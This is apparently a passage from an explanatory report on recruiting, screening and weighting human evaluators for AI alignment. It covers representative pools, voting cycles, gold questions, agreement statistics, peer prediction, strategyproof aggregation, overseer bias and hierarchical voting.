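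Samples of 100 white participants seemed to do slightly better for the population as a whole than representative samples, while leaving non-white people worse off. An organiser who looked only at the average would have picked the white sample. No pool could have satisfied everyone, because participants preferred even the most popular model only 45% of the time when they compared it with three others. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the same data to study fitting models to individual people instead.

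PRISM compared existing models but did not train new ones on different groups' ratings. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did both in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression on a five-point scale, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating rather than gaps between average scores.

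The researchers then trained seven small language models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. The effects were clear but modest. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black participants'. Another AI model did the scoring, though it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. The sample also contained too few conservatives and older people.

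How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Compared with no extra training, keeping every rating cut toxicity by 24.2 points, while taking the majority verdict on each answer cut it by only 15.8. Keeping every rating also gave the models more examples to learn from, but that does not fully explain the difference. Averaging the ratings leaves one verdict per answer, as majority voting does, yet it cut toxicity by 22.9 points. A company could therefore recruit a varied pool and still lose much of the benefit by taking majority votes. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) modelled how individual annotators judge safety. It found that priorities differed between demographic groups and identified views that a majority vote would suppress.

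Not every study finds such differences. *Beyond Demographics* (2025), which trained language models to predict individual annotators' ratings, found no relevant link between those ratings and the annotators' backgrounds. The results may be compatible, since two groups' average ratings can differ even when group membership barely helps predict one person's ratings. Ali and colleagues found substantial disagreement within every group they compared. Demographic quotas that ensure a group is present may therefore still miss some of its opinions. If a particular opinion matters to the question, the organiser could ask volunteers about it and set a quota for it.

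Collective Constitutional AI tested whether public input could shape a model through written principles instead of ratings. The participants proposed 1,127 statements about how an AI system should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. After the researchers had removed duplicates and unsuitable proposals, 275 statements remained. Software then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

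score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

They kept statements that scored at least about 0.72. If everyone in the larger group agreed with a statement but only 40% of the smaller group did, it would score 0.40 and fail, despite the support of nearly 80% of all participants. The scoring rule therefore gives a large dissenting group something close to a veto. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) nevertheless describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is more accurate for small minorities. If 50 people in the smaller group opposed a statement, they would lower that group's agreement rate by only about 13 percentage points, and the statement could still pass.

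Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own. The public's model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused to answer. These results show that public input can produce a usable model, but not how much the makeup of the pool mattered, because the researchers did not repeat the process with a different pool of people.

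### When a varied pool has no consistent ranking

A varied pool can also produce verdicts that no reward model can fit. Suppose three equal groups of annotators rank answers A, B and C. The first group ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of the annotators then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each annotator is consistent, but their pooled preferences form a loop, which social choice theorists call a Condorcet cycle.

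Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a two-thirds preference for one answer over another requires a score gap of about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). A would have to score 0.69 more than B, B 0.69 more than C, and C 0.69 more than A, which is impossible. The reward model's best fit gives all three the same score, which predicts an even split on every pair.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, work out what such cycles cost. "Representation" in their title does not refer to who is in the pool. It means the features by which a reward model tells answers apart. If the features are too coarse, the model treats different answers as identical and misses real preferences. Finer features fix that, but they can also expose cycles that no set of scores can fit. The paper proves that the reward model's avoidable error is at least

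2*e* + (*ℓ*² / 2) × *P*

Here *e* measures the error from treating different answers as the same, and *P* is the probability that three randomly chosen answers form a cycle, with uncertain comparisons given less weight. *P* counts only cycles in which every majority exceeds one half by a chosen margin, and *ℓ* grows with that margin. Making the features finer never increases *e* or lowers the paper's guaranteed minimum for *P*. *P* itself could still fall, so the theorem does not prove that finer features always make the second problem worse.

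The result depends on three main assumptions. The first is that each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry formula with their own scores, which may differ from other people's by any amount. The second is that finer features preserve every distinction that coarser ones make. The third is that the gaps between the reward model's scores stay within limits set by the pooled preferences. In experiments with simulated annotators and with real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the first kind of error fell and the second rose as the features became finer. The total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

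The experiments did not compare more and less varied pools, but in theory annotators can produce a cycle only if their scores differ. A company could therefore make its reward model fit better by hiring people who think alike. That would be a bad reason to hire them, because the people affected would still disagree and the company would no longer be measuring that disagreement. It would do better to look for cycles in its data and decide openly how to handle them, for example with an explicit voting rule or different models for different groups.

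No voting rule is beyond criticism, however. Mishra applies a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow about rules that combine individual rankings of three or more options into one. No such rule can at once always respect unanimous preferences, compare two options without regard to a third, produce a consistent ranking and avoid making one person a dictator. Mishra concludes that even with a perfectly representative pool, companies would still have to choose a rule, and that they should publish their choice. Conitzer and colleagues are less pessimistic. They explain that the usual response is to relax the requirement to ignore third options, which leaves many reasonable rules.

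### Lay people and expertise

Members of a representative pool may know little about the system they are judging, and the pilots for Collective Constitutional AI suggest that this is a problem. Participants were often confused when they had no examples to follow, and they proposed principles outside the scope of the exercise. The researchers first tried to educate people about generative AI, then resorted to turning away those unfamiliar with it, which excluded some of the people the model might affect.

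More thorough help might have allowed them to stay. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, an assembly of ordinary citizens, had a technical advisory group of 19 experts and a legal group of six, according to *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy*. The lawyers helped turn the citizens' proposals into legal text, so the citizens did not need to know how to draft a law. This much support is much easier to provide for a panel that meets over several sessions than for a thousand people who each spend a short time online.

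An AI company could divide the work in a similar way. A lay panel might decide how cautious a chatbot should be when someone asks about medicine, while pharmacists check the doses it gives. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) also proposes combining the public's will with expert intelligence to align language models. The division is harder when a decision about values depends on technical detail. For example, a panel can decide how much risk is acceptable in answers about chemistry, but only a chemist may be able to tell which sentence creates the risk.

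Experts who brief a panel can influence it, so their selection also matters. In the French case, the prime minister nominated two co-chairs of a governance committee, the co-chairs appointed 13 further members, and the committee appointed the experts. A separate group of three guarantors monitored the process for impartiality. To check for the experts' influence, an organiser could split a panel at random, have different experts brief each half, and compare the verdicts.

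## Detecting false reports and biased judgement

A representative pool can still include people who rush, lie or misjudge. A surprising verdict has at least four possible explanations. The evaluator may have been careless, may have lied about their opinion, may be sincerely biased, or may disagree for good reasons. The organiser wants to prevent carelessness and lying, which both produce false reports, and to correct sincere bias, but legitimate disagreement is often what the organiser set out to measure.

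| Explanation | Typical pattern in the data | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Wrong answers to easy questions, different answers to the same question, very fast work | Confusing instructions, or a question on which the evaluator has no opinion |
| Deliberate false report | Good work on most questions, with errors that favour one company or group | Sincere bias |
| Sincere bias | Consistent errors in one direction | Lying, or a "right" answer that is itself disputed |
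| Legitimate disagreement | Consistent verdicts that differ from the majority's, for reasons the evaluator can explain | Bias, or a different reading of the question |

An evaluator who lies to help a company can give the same verdicts as one who sincerely overrates it. Hiding the companies' names would show whether the names affect the verdicts, but not whether the evaluator is lying. To detect lying, the organiser needs other evidence, such as payments or messages.

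Annotators who have no opinion can also be mistaken for careless ones. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched the PRISM data for annotators who had rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 cases in which the ratings differed by 15 points or more out of 100. One annotator rated a chatbot's routine greeting 10, 50 and 100. The researchers concluded that in 25 of the 44 cases the annotator had no real opinion, because the content offered nothing to judge. In another 14, the annotator seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. One, for example, gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could find either balanced or evasive. Only four cases looked like confusion or inattention. The researchers sorted the cases by their own reading of the content, so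 the proportions are rough. But they also report that annotators who passed attention checks were still inconsistent, which suggests that removing careless people would not remove the inconsistency.

### Gold questions

Gold questions can serve as an entrance test or as hidden checks within ordinary work. Suppose careful evaluators answer them correctly 90% of the time and guessers half the time, and that 200 of 1,000 applicants are guessers. The organiser asks ten gold questions and admits anyone who gets at least eight right.

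| | Applicants | Chance of passing | Expected number admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 800 | 93.0% | 744 |
| Guessers | 200 | 5.5% | 11 |

The test cuts the guessers' share from 20% to about 1.5%, at the price of turning away 56 careful people.

The result is much worse if some of the gold answers are open to dispute. Suppose 100 of the careful applicants belong to a minority that rejects two of the ten gold answers. They lose those two marks, so they pass only if they get the other eight right, which happens about 43% of the time (0.9^8). They make up 12.5% of the careful applicants but only about 6% of the careful evaluators admitted. The organiser may never notice, because a careful person who disagrees with two gold answers gets the same score as someone who got two wrong by rushing.

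A longer test does not help if the same share of answers is contested. With 50 gold questions and a pass mark of 40, fewer than one guesser in 80,000 would pass, while 99% of the careful majority would. But if the minority rejects ten of the 50 answers, its members must get all the other 40 right to pass, and only about 1.5% would. It works better if the organiser first has people from different groups try the gold questions, then drops any that a sizeable number of careful people reject.

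Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, agree that gold questions need highly certain answers, and add that the questions should look like ordinary ones. To test the second point, they recruited 90 annotators on Prolific and gave some of them realistic gold questions and others obvious checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. Passing the realistic questions was a better predictor of accuracy on the rest of the work than passing the obvious checks.

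Liu and colleagues use a reward model to choose gold questions, keeping the comparisons it is most certain about. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the human verdict in over 90% of the tenth of comparisons where it was most certain. This method takes little effort, but the reward model learned from earlier annotators, so their blind spots could carry over into the test for new annotators. The researchers suggest that human experts could filter the questions afterwards.

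Annotators can also adjust their effort to the test. In the researchers' mathematical model, a company pays a bonus to annotators who do well enough on *n* gold questions. If annotators' effort were fixed, the randomness in who gets the bonus would shrink exponentially as *n* grew. But a more reliable test lets annotators reduce their effort until they are only just good enough to pass, where luck still affects the result. The randomness then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), so going from 25 to 100 gold questions reduces it by a factor of about 2.4. The researchers recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions.

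Collusion can defeat the test more completely. An organiser with few gold questions has to give the same ones to many annotators, who can compare their questions and spot the repeats. They can then answer those carefully and guess on the rest.

### Agreement and consistency

An organiser without fixed answers can compare evaluators with each other. Raw agreement can mislead, because people agree by chance. Two annotators who each flag a random tenth of all replies as harmful will agree 82% of the time, mostly because both leave the same replies unflagged. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

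kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For these two annotators kappa is zero. If they agreed 91% of the time, it would be 0.5. Two annotators who copied each other would get a perfect score of 1, so a high kappa doesn't rule out collusion. As Coyne argues, agreement tests quality only where evaluators ought to agree.

Even then, the question itself may cause low agreement. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied questions to which one person may consider several answers reasonable. If half the annotators call a reply toxic and half do not, they may firmly disagree, or they may all think both answers are defensible and pick one because the form allows only one. The researchers prove that the organiser cannot tell these situations apart from the forced choices alone, unless the instructions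 specify what to do when several answers seem right. Possible remedies are to add a "maybe" option for such cases or to let annotators mark every answer they find reasonable.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters for choosing AI judges, which are language models that rate other models' outputs in place of people. They compared eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks. On toxicity, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small second from last when the researchers used forced choices. When they used the sets of answers that people found reasonable, Mistral Small ranked first and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did 30% worse. A company that screens human evaluators by their agreement with forced choices risks the same mistake, though the experiment tested only the selection of AI judges.

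A second kind of check is to ask evaluators the same questions twice and compare their answers. In *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025) gave ten graduates a reasoning test and then had them judge, twice, whether 25 answers from GPT-4 were correct. High scorers on the test kept the same verdict 92% of the time, compared with 45% for low scorers. High scorers disagreed with an expert's labels on 8% of answers, and low scorers on 34%.

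This is weak evidence that companies should select evaluators by reasoning ability. The paper does not give the size of either group, and one doctoral student wrote all the expert labels. The low scorers' consistency is also hard to interpret, since someone tossing a coin would repeat a yes-or-no verdict about half the time. Above all, the questions were reasoning problems with correct answers, similar to those in the screening test, so the results cannot show whether good reasoners judge tone or offence better.

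Filtering out inconsistent people can also change the verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. One annotator gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

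Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. But an annotator can be consistent without being accurate, for example by giving every prompt 100. People who rate most prompts near the top of the scale also have less room to vary, which may explain part of the gap. The researchers acknowledge that they do not know whether filtering would improve reward models.

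### Weighting instead of removing

An organiser can keep every evaluator and give the better ones more weight. Consider a yes-or-no question and three evaluators with competence 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, whose errors are independent. A simple majority is right in two situations:

- The strong evaluator is right and at least one of the others is too: 0.9 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) = 75.6%.
- The strong evaluator is wrong but both others are right: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6%.

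The total is 79.2%, so the majority does worse than the strong evaluator would alone.

The best weight for an evaluator with competence *c* is the log-odds, ln(*c* / (1 − *c*)). If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, each verdict multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by *c* / (1 − *c*), and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying odds. The strong evaluator gets a weight of about 2.20 and the others about 0.41 each. The others cannot outvote the strong one even together, so the group is right 90% of the time. Outvoting it would take six evaluators of competence 0.6, all on the same side. A guesser gets a weight of zero, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their "yes" counts as evidence for "no".

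This works only if the organiser knows how competent each evaluator is. An organiser who mistook a weak evaluator for the strong one would always follow the weak one and be right only 60% of the time, which is worse than using no weights.

### Estimating answers and competence together

Gold questions can measure evaluators' competence, but so can patterns of agreement, even when nobody knows any of the right answers. An evaluator's advantage over guessing is 2*c* − 1, which is 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 for the three evaluators above. If errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, two evaluators with advantages *a* and *b* agree on a fraction (1 + *ab*)/2 of questions. The strong evaluator therefore agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and the two weak ones agree with each other 52% of the time.

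An organiser who sees only these agreement rates can use them to calculate the strong evaluator's competence. Doubling each rate and subtracting one gives the products of the advantages, which are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. The square of the strong evaluator's advantage is then 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so the advantage is 0.8 and the competence is 0.9, which matches the true value. But the calculation needs a lot of data. With 1,000 questions, chance could easily move the 52% by three points in either direction, enough to ruin the estimate.

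The Dawid-Skene method, published in 1979, uses the same kind of information for any number of evaluators. It alternates between estimating the correct answers and estimating each evaluator's accuracy.

1. Start with a provisional probability for each answer, for example the share of evaluators who chose it.
2. Using those probabilities, estimate how often each evaluator says "harmful" when the right answer is "harmful", and how often when it is "harmless".
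3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to evaluators who seem accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Because step 2 keeps the two kinds of error separate, the method can correct some sincere biases. If an evaluator calls nearly everything harmful, the method gives little weight to that person's "harmful" ratings but substantial weight to a rare "harmless" one.

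The method assumes that each question has one right answer, that evaluators do better than chance overall, and that their errors are independent once the right answer is fixed. Collusion breaks the last assumption. If the two weak evaluators above agree to give identical verdicts, the same calculation from agreement rates estimates their competence at 1 and the strong evaluator's at 0.58, so the organiser would trust the colluders completely. A bias that most evaluators share has a similar effect. If most of them mistake confident answers for accurate ones, the method will count those answers as correct and give less weight to evaluators who judge them accurately.

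*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same idea to chatbot training. It estimates annotators' reliability and the hidden correct labels together, and reports better results than widely used training methods. According to the paper, however, most of these tasks are open-ended and have no objectively correct answer. "Reliability" may therefore partly measure how closely an annotator's taste matches other people's.

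### Paying for honest reports

Peer prediction is a way of paying evaluators that is meant to reward honesty when nobody can check the answers. A simple scheme pays an evaluator for agreeing with a peer on the same question, and deducts pay according to how often their answers to different questions match. Without the deduction, evaluators could earn the most by all giving the same answer to everything.

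Suppose half the replies are safe and two careful evaluators each judge 90% of them correctly. They agree 82% of the time on the same question, and their answers to different questions match 50% of the time, so they score the difference, 32 points. If both call everything safe, their answers always match, on the same question or different ones, so they score zero, as they would if they guessed.

Colluders can still beat the scheme. If both people in a pair agree to call a reply safe whenever it has an even number of words, they match every time on the same question but only about half the time on different ones. They score 50 points, more than the honest pair, without reading the replies. Pairing people at random makes this harder, since the trick scores nothing against an honest peer. In this example, colluding then scores higher than honesty only if the chance of meeting a fellow colluder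 is above about 39%.

In another scheme, the Bayesian truth serum, evaluators give their own answer and predict how others will answer. The scheme rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. If 30% of evaluators find a joke offensive but the average prediction was 20%, those who said "offensive" earn a bonus. The reasoning is that people take their own opinion as a sign of what others think, so each expects the rest to underestimate how common that opinion is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents such payments as a way to get honest subjective reports for RLHF when no correct answer is available.

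Many of these schemes assume that everyone starts with the same beliefs about the likely answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models, calls this assumption unrealistic and proves that a sufficiently large and diverse pool makes it unnecessary. However, the scheme could still fail if many people in the pool coordinate. Rewarding effort may also be unfair to people who have little time or are new to the task, as *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) warns, and these may be people whom the organiser worked hard to recruit.

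### Rules that do not reward exaggeration

Some evaluators misreport because they want to change the model. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), annotators have a reason to do this once they understand how the company combines their verdicts. Ordinary RLHF behaves much like the Borda count, a voting rule that gives options points for their place in each ranking. Under that rule, a voter who likes A best, B nearly as much and C least can help A by ranking B last.

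A rule is strategyproof if no evaluator can get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others do. The median is the standard example. If five evaluators honestly rate an answer 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, both the average and the median are 60. The evaluator whose honest rating is 80 can raise the average to 64 by reporting 100, but the median stays at 60. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) notes that in Francis Galton's experiment, in which people at a fair guessed the weight of an ox, nobody could have moved the median guess in the direction they wanted by lying.

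Taking the median of evaluators' estimates can produce contradictory results when the questions depend on each other. Suppose three evaluators estimate how many harmful answers of two types a chatbot gives per thousand, and the total. The first reports 10, 0 and 10, the second 0, 10 and 10, and the third 0, 0 and 0. The median is 0 for each type but 10 for the total, which should equal the sum of the two types.

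In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study the same problem in model training. They prove that under existing methods for combining diverse preferences, a single strategic annotator can in the worst case make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, the annotator changes the system's behaviour in ways that matter by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody, including the annotator, cares about.

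Full protection against false reports can make the model much worse. The researchers prove that with *k* annotators, any strategyproof method can do *k* times worse than the best possible model. With 20 annotators, the group might get only a twentieth of the average benefit it could have had. This is the worst case, and a typical group might lose much less. The proof uses a classic voting theorem. With three or more options, a strategyproof rule must either let one fixed voter decide everything or only ever choose between the same two options.

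The researchers' own method gives only approximate protection against lying. It fits a separate reward model to each annotator, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the behaviour that looks best under a cautious estimate of those medians. The possible gain from lying shrinks as each annotator makes more comparisons, and if the number of annotators also grows, the result approaches the best possible one. The proof assumes that each annotator's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, that the system can adjust each feature independently, and that the comparisons cover the range of possible behaviour. A company would also need many comparisons from each person, whereas ordinary RLHF can pool a few from each.

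*Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) proves that, for any group of three or more evaluators, taking the median of each quality separately is the best strategyproof rule that treats all evaluators alike. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that ordinary RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule if annotators' choices are perfectly consistent. Annotators can then lie about which answer they prefer, but not about how strongly they prefer it. Annotators who give the same greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 are far from perfectly consistent.

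The guarantee from Kleine Buening and colleagues covers only an annotator acting alone. Suppose three evaluators rate how cautious and how warm a chatbot should be, from 0 to 10, and the median rating sets each level. Ann wants caution 0 and warmth 5, Ben wants caution 5 and warmth 0, and Carol wants 10 for both. If all three report honestly, both medians are 5. But if Ann cares mainly about caution and Ben about warmth, they can agree that Ben will report 0 for caution and Ann will report 0 for warmth. Both medians then fall to 0. Ann and Ben each get the level they want on the trait they care about most, and both levels move further from what Carol wants.

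Bribery causes a different problem, because strategyproofness depends on evaluators caring only about the result. In the earlier group of five, someone could pay the evaluator whose honest report would be 60 to report 100, and the median would rise to 70. A faction that controls three of the five can set the median to any value.

The method in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) limits how much a coordinated group can gain. A group with a share *w* of the population can raise the probability of its favourite answer to at most (*w* + 1)/2. For a group with a 20% share, this is 60%, so the group can still gain a lot.

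### Biases among overseers

Overseers can bring their own biases to decisions they are supposed to protect from bias. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested this in an experiment led by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They had 528 members of the public add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

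Some professionals decided alone. Others received advice from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told them which system they had.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one. They followed neither closely, and chose an applicant with a clearly better grade only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by following the advice. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans overall. The fair system removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias, while the generic one shifted choices against women and Italians. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices equally in all three conditions.

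The stakes were only a few euros and real employers have other checks, so these effects may differ in size in the workplace. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for their direction. In its résumé-screening experiment with 528 participants, biased AI recommendations also altered people's decisions. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the Joint Research Centre's experiment that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

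Bias of this kind is hard to prove against one person. An unbiased overseer who chose 12 times between an equally qualified man and woman would have a 7% chance of picking the man at least nine times, so about seven in 100 unbiased overseers would look suspicious. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend looking for patterns in the decisions where overseers override the AI system. An employer could also slip in pairs of applications that differ only in gender or nationality. Either choice in a single pair is acceptable, but over many pairs an unbiased overseer should choose each gender or nationality about equally often.

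### Statistical filters compared with vetting

A selection body can look for problems that verdicts do not reveal by interviewing candidates, asking them to explain past decisions and checking who pays them. Checking who pays them matters most for outside evaluators, who may have a financial reason to please the company they judge. A statistical filter can work without these checks, but only if there is a record of the candidates' past work.

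| Problem | Statistical filter | Vetting by a selection body |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing or haste | Good, with enough gold or repeated questions | Poor, because people behave well in interviews |
| Lying for one side | Finds one-sided errors if the right answers are known | Can find payments, ties and motives |
| Sincere bias | Finds it over many comparable decisions | Finds only what candidates admit or their past work reveals |
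| Collusion | Can flag identical errors, but may reward them | Can find connections between candidates |
| Legitimate disagreement | Easily mistakes it for error | Can ask for reasons, but may dislike them |

Vetting would probably do little to reduce inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained almost none of the variation between annotators, so there was no obvious type of person to exclude. Interviews may also be a poor guide to bias. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, 51% of the professionals said they preferred male applicants, yet those who worked without AI chose women more often.

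For overseers, however, a filter may have too little data. A board member might decide on the release of a few models a year, far too few for any of the statistics above. Sterz and colleagues require overseers to have suitable intentions, which someone has to assess before a crisis. But neither method can fix a badly designed job. Sterz and colleagues cite supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little may happen that no normal person could stay attentive.

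### Who checks the checker?

Every filter depends on somebody's judgement about what counts as a good verdict. Alsagheer and colleagues propose a decentralised autonomous organisation, a body that runs on rules written in shared software, to recruit, rank and pay evaluators according to their past reliability. The software could apply the rules without favouritism, but someone would still have to supply the answers that define reliability, as the doctoral student did in the researchers' experiment.

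An organiser can test its filter by admitting a random sample of applicants who failed and comparing their work with that of people who passed, without telling the assessors who is who. If the two groups do equally well, the filter is turning good people away. The assessors should not be the people who wrote the gold questions, or they will repeat the same mistakes. A selection body can similarly have a second panel review some of its rejections without seeing the first decision. It should also record its reasons, because an interview may leave only an impression, unlike a filter, which leaves a score that others can recalculate.

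In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what the policies ask. He proposes requiring government agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and to obtain democratic approval, before they use an algorithm. The same demand for evidence would suit a company that relies on screened evaluators, which could publish its pass marks, rejection rates by group and the results of admitting people who failed the screening.

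Later events can show whether a factual judgement was right, so the chain of checkers can end there. If a model causes harm after evaluators judged it safe, the organiser learns which of them missed the danger. Later events won't settle disputes about values, so people whom a filter excludes need a way to see and challenge the disputed answers.

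## Whether another layer makes verdicts more accurate

After screening the evaluators, an organiser must decide whether to have them all judge together or add a layer between them and the verdict. Researchers have modelled both voting in groups and groups that choose representatives, building on an old result about simple majority voting.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet worked out how often a majority is right. Suppose an odd number *n* of evaluators answer a yes-or-no question, and each has competence *c*. The probability that the majority is right is

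P(*n*, *c*) = Σ [*n*! / (*j*! (*n* − *j*)!)] × *c*^*j* × (1 − *c*)^(*n* − *j*), summed over every *j* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

Each term is the probability that exactly *j* evaluators are right, and the sum covers every *j* that makes a majority. According to the theorem, if *c* is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises with *n* and approaches 1. At a competence of 0.6, the majority is right 64.8% of the time with three evaluators, 73.3% with nine and about 91% with 45. If *c* is below one half, the probability falls toward 0 as *n* rises. With nine evaluators of competence 0.4, the majority is right only 26.7% of the time, compared with 40% for any one of them alone.

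The theorem assumes that there are two possible answers, one of them correct. It also assumes that all evaluators are equally competent, that their errors are independent, that everyone votes, and that the organiser counts all the votes together.

### Counting votes in groups

Suppose the organiser splits nine evaluators with competence 0.6 into three groups of three. Each group's majority is right 64.8% of the time, so the final count works like a vote among three evaluators with competence 0.648:

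0.648³ + 3 × 0.648² × 0.352 = 71.6%

That is slightly worse than the 73.3% for a direct count. As in the earlier example with nine annotators, grouping turns a correct majority into a wrong verdict when five evaluators are right but three of them are in one group and the other two are in different groups. It produces a correct verdict that a direct count would miss when only four are right but they form majorities in two groups. Each case can happen in 27 ways, but at this competence any particular pattern with five right is 1.5 times as likely as one with four right, so grouping loses more correct verdicts than it adds.

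Böttcher and Kernell (2021), in *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems*, prove that a direct majority is more accurate than any grouped count, however many levels it has, if evaluators' errors are independent and all evaluators have the same competence, above 0.5 but below 1. They also prove that for large electorates, two levels reduce accuracy most when the number of groups equals the number of people in each. The table shows the effect for 81 evaluators with competence 0.55.

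| How the organiser counts | Majority is right | Fewest votes that can win |
|---|---|---|
| All 81 together | 81.7% | 41 |
| 3 groups of 27 | 78.5% | 28 |
| 27 groups of 3 | 78.5% | 28 |
| 9 groups of 9 | 77.7% | 25 |

With nine groups of nine, 25 people can outvote the other 56 if five of them are in each of five groups. Böttcher and Kernell point out that this also makes it easier for a party to win by redrawing voting districts.

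Whether to use groups at all matters more than how large they are. Kao and Couzin (2019), in *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy*, found the same pattern in a model of animal groups such as fish schools. They measure the information loss by effective group size, the number of individuals who would be equally accurate in a direct vote. The nine evaluators in three groups have an effective group size of about seven and a half.

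### When grouping helps

Böttcher and Kernell's main exception arises when competent people are concentrated in groups where many abstain. Their example has three groups of five people. In two groups, two members abstain and all the voters are equally competent. In the third, everyone votes, and each voter's chance of being right equals the other groups' voters' chance of being wrong. The gap between direct and grouped counts is widest when voters in the first two groups have about a 0.9 chance of being right and those in the third have about a 0.1 chance. A direct count is then right 68.5% of the time, because six good voters face five bad ones. A grouped count is right 94.5% of the time, because the bad group gets only one of the three votes.

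Abstention explains only part of the grouped count's advantage. If all 15 people voted, the direct count would be right 95.4% of the time and the grouped count 98.3%, so grouping also helps by confining the bad judges to one group. But the organiser has to know that most groups are good. If the two groups with abstainers were the incompetent ones, the grouped count would be right only 5.5% of the time, compared with 31.5% for the direct count.

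Weighting votes can provide much of the same correction without groups. If the organiser counted all 11 votes together but gave each of the six votes from the low-turnout groups a weight of 5/3, to make up for the abstainers, the result would be right 92.6% of the time. An AI company whose careful annotators skip many questions could weight their answers in the same way.

### Groups that choose a representative

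Choosing representatives, unlike grouped voting, can raise the competence of those who judge. Magdon-Ismail and Xia (2018) model this in *A Mathematical Model For Optimal Decisions In A Representative Democracy* by dividing people into groups of *K*. Each group picks one member, and these representatives decide by majority vote.

Suppose people's competence is spread evenly between *a* and *b*. If each group picks its best member, a representative's expected competence is

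*a* + (*b* − *a*) × *K* / (*K* + 1)

The reason is that *K* random points divide a line into *K* + 1 gaps that are equal on average, so the highest point lies on average *K*/(*K* + 1) of the way up.

Take 45 people whose competence lies between 0.3 and 0.6, in nine groups of five.

| Who judges | Average competence | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| All 45 people | 0.45 | 25% |
| Nine representatives, each the best of five | 0.55 | 62% |
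| Nine representatives picked at random | 0.45 | 38% |
| Nine representatives, each the worst of five | 0.35 | 17% |

Randomly chosen representatives reach the right verdict more often than all 45 judges voting together, although they are no more competent. This is because extra votes make the majority less accurate when the average judge is wrong more often than right. Having fewer judges therefore raises accuracy from 25% to 38%, and choosing them well raises it further, to 62%. If groups pick their worst members, verdicts are less accurate than if everyone votes.

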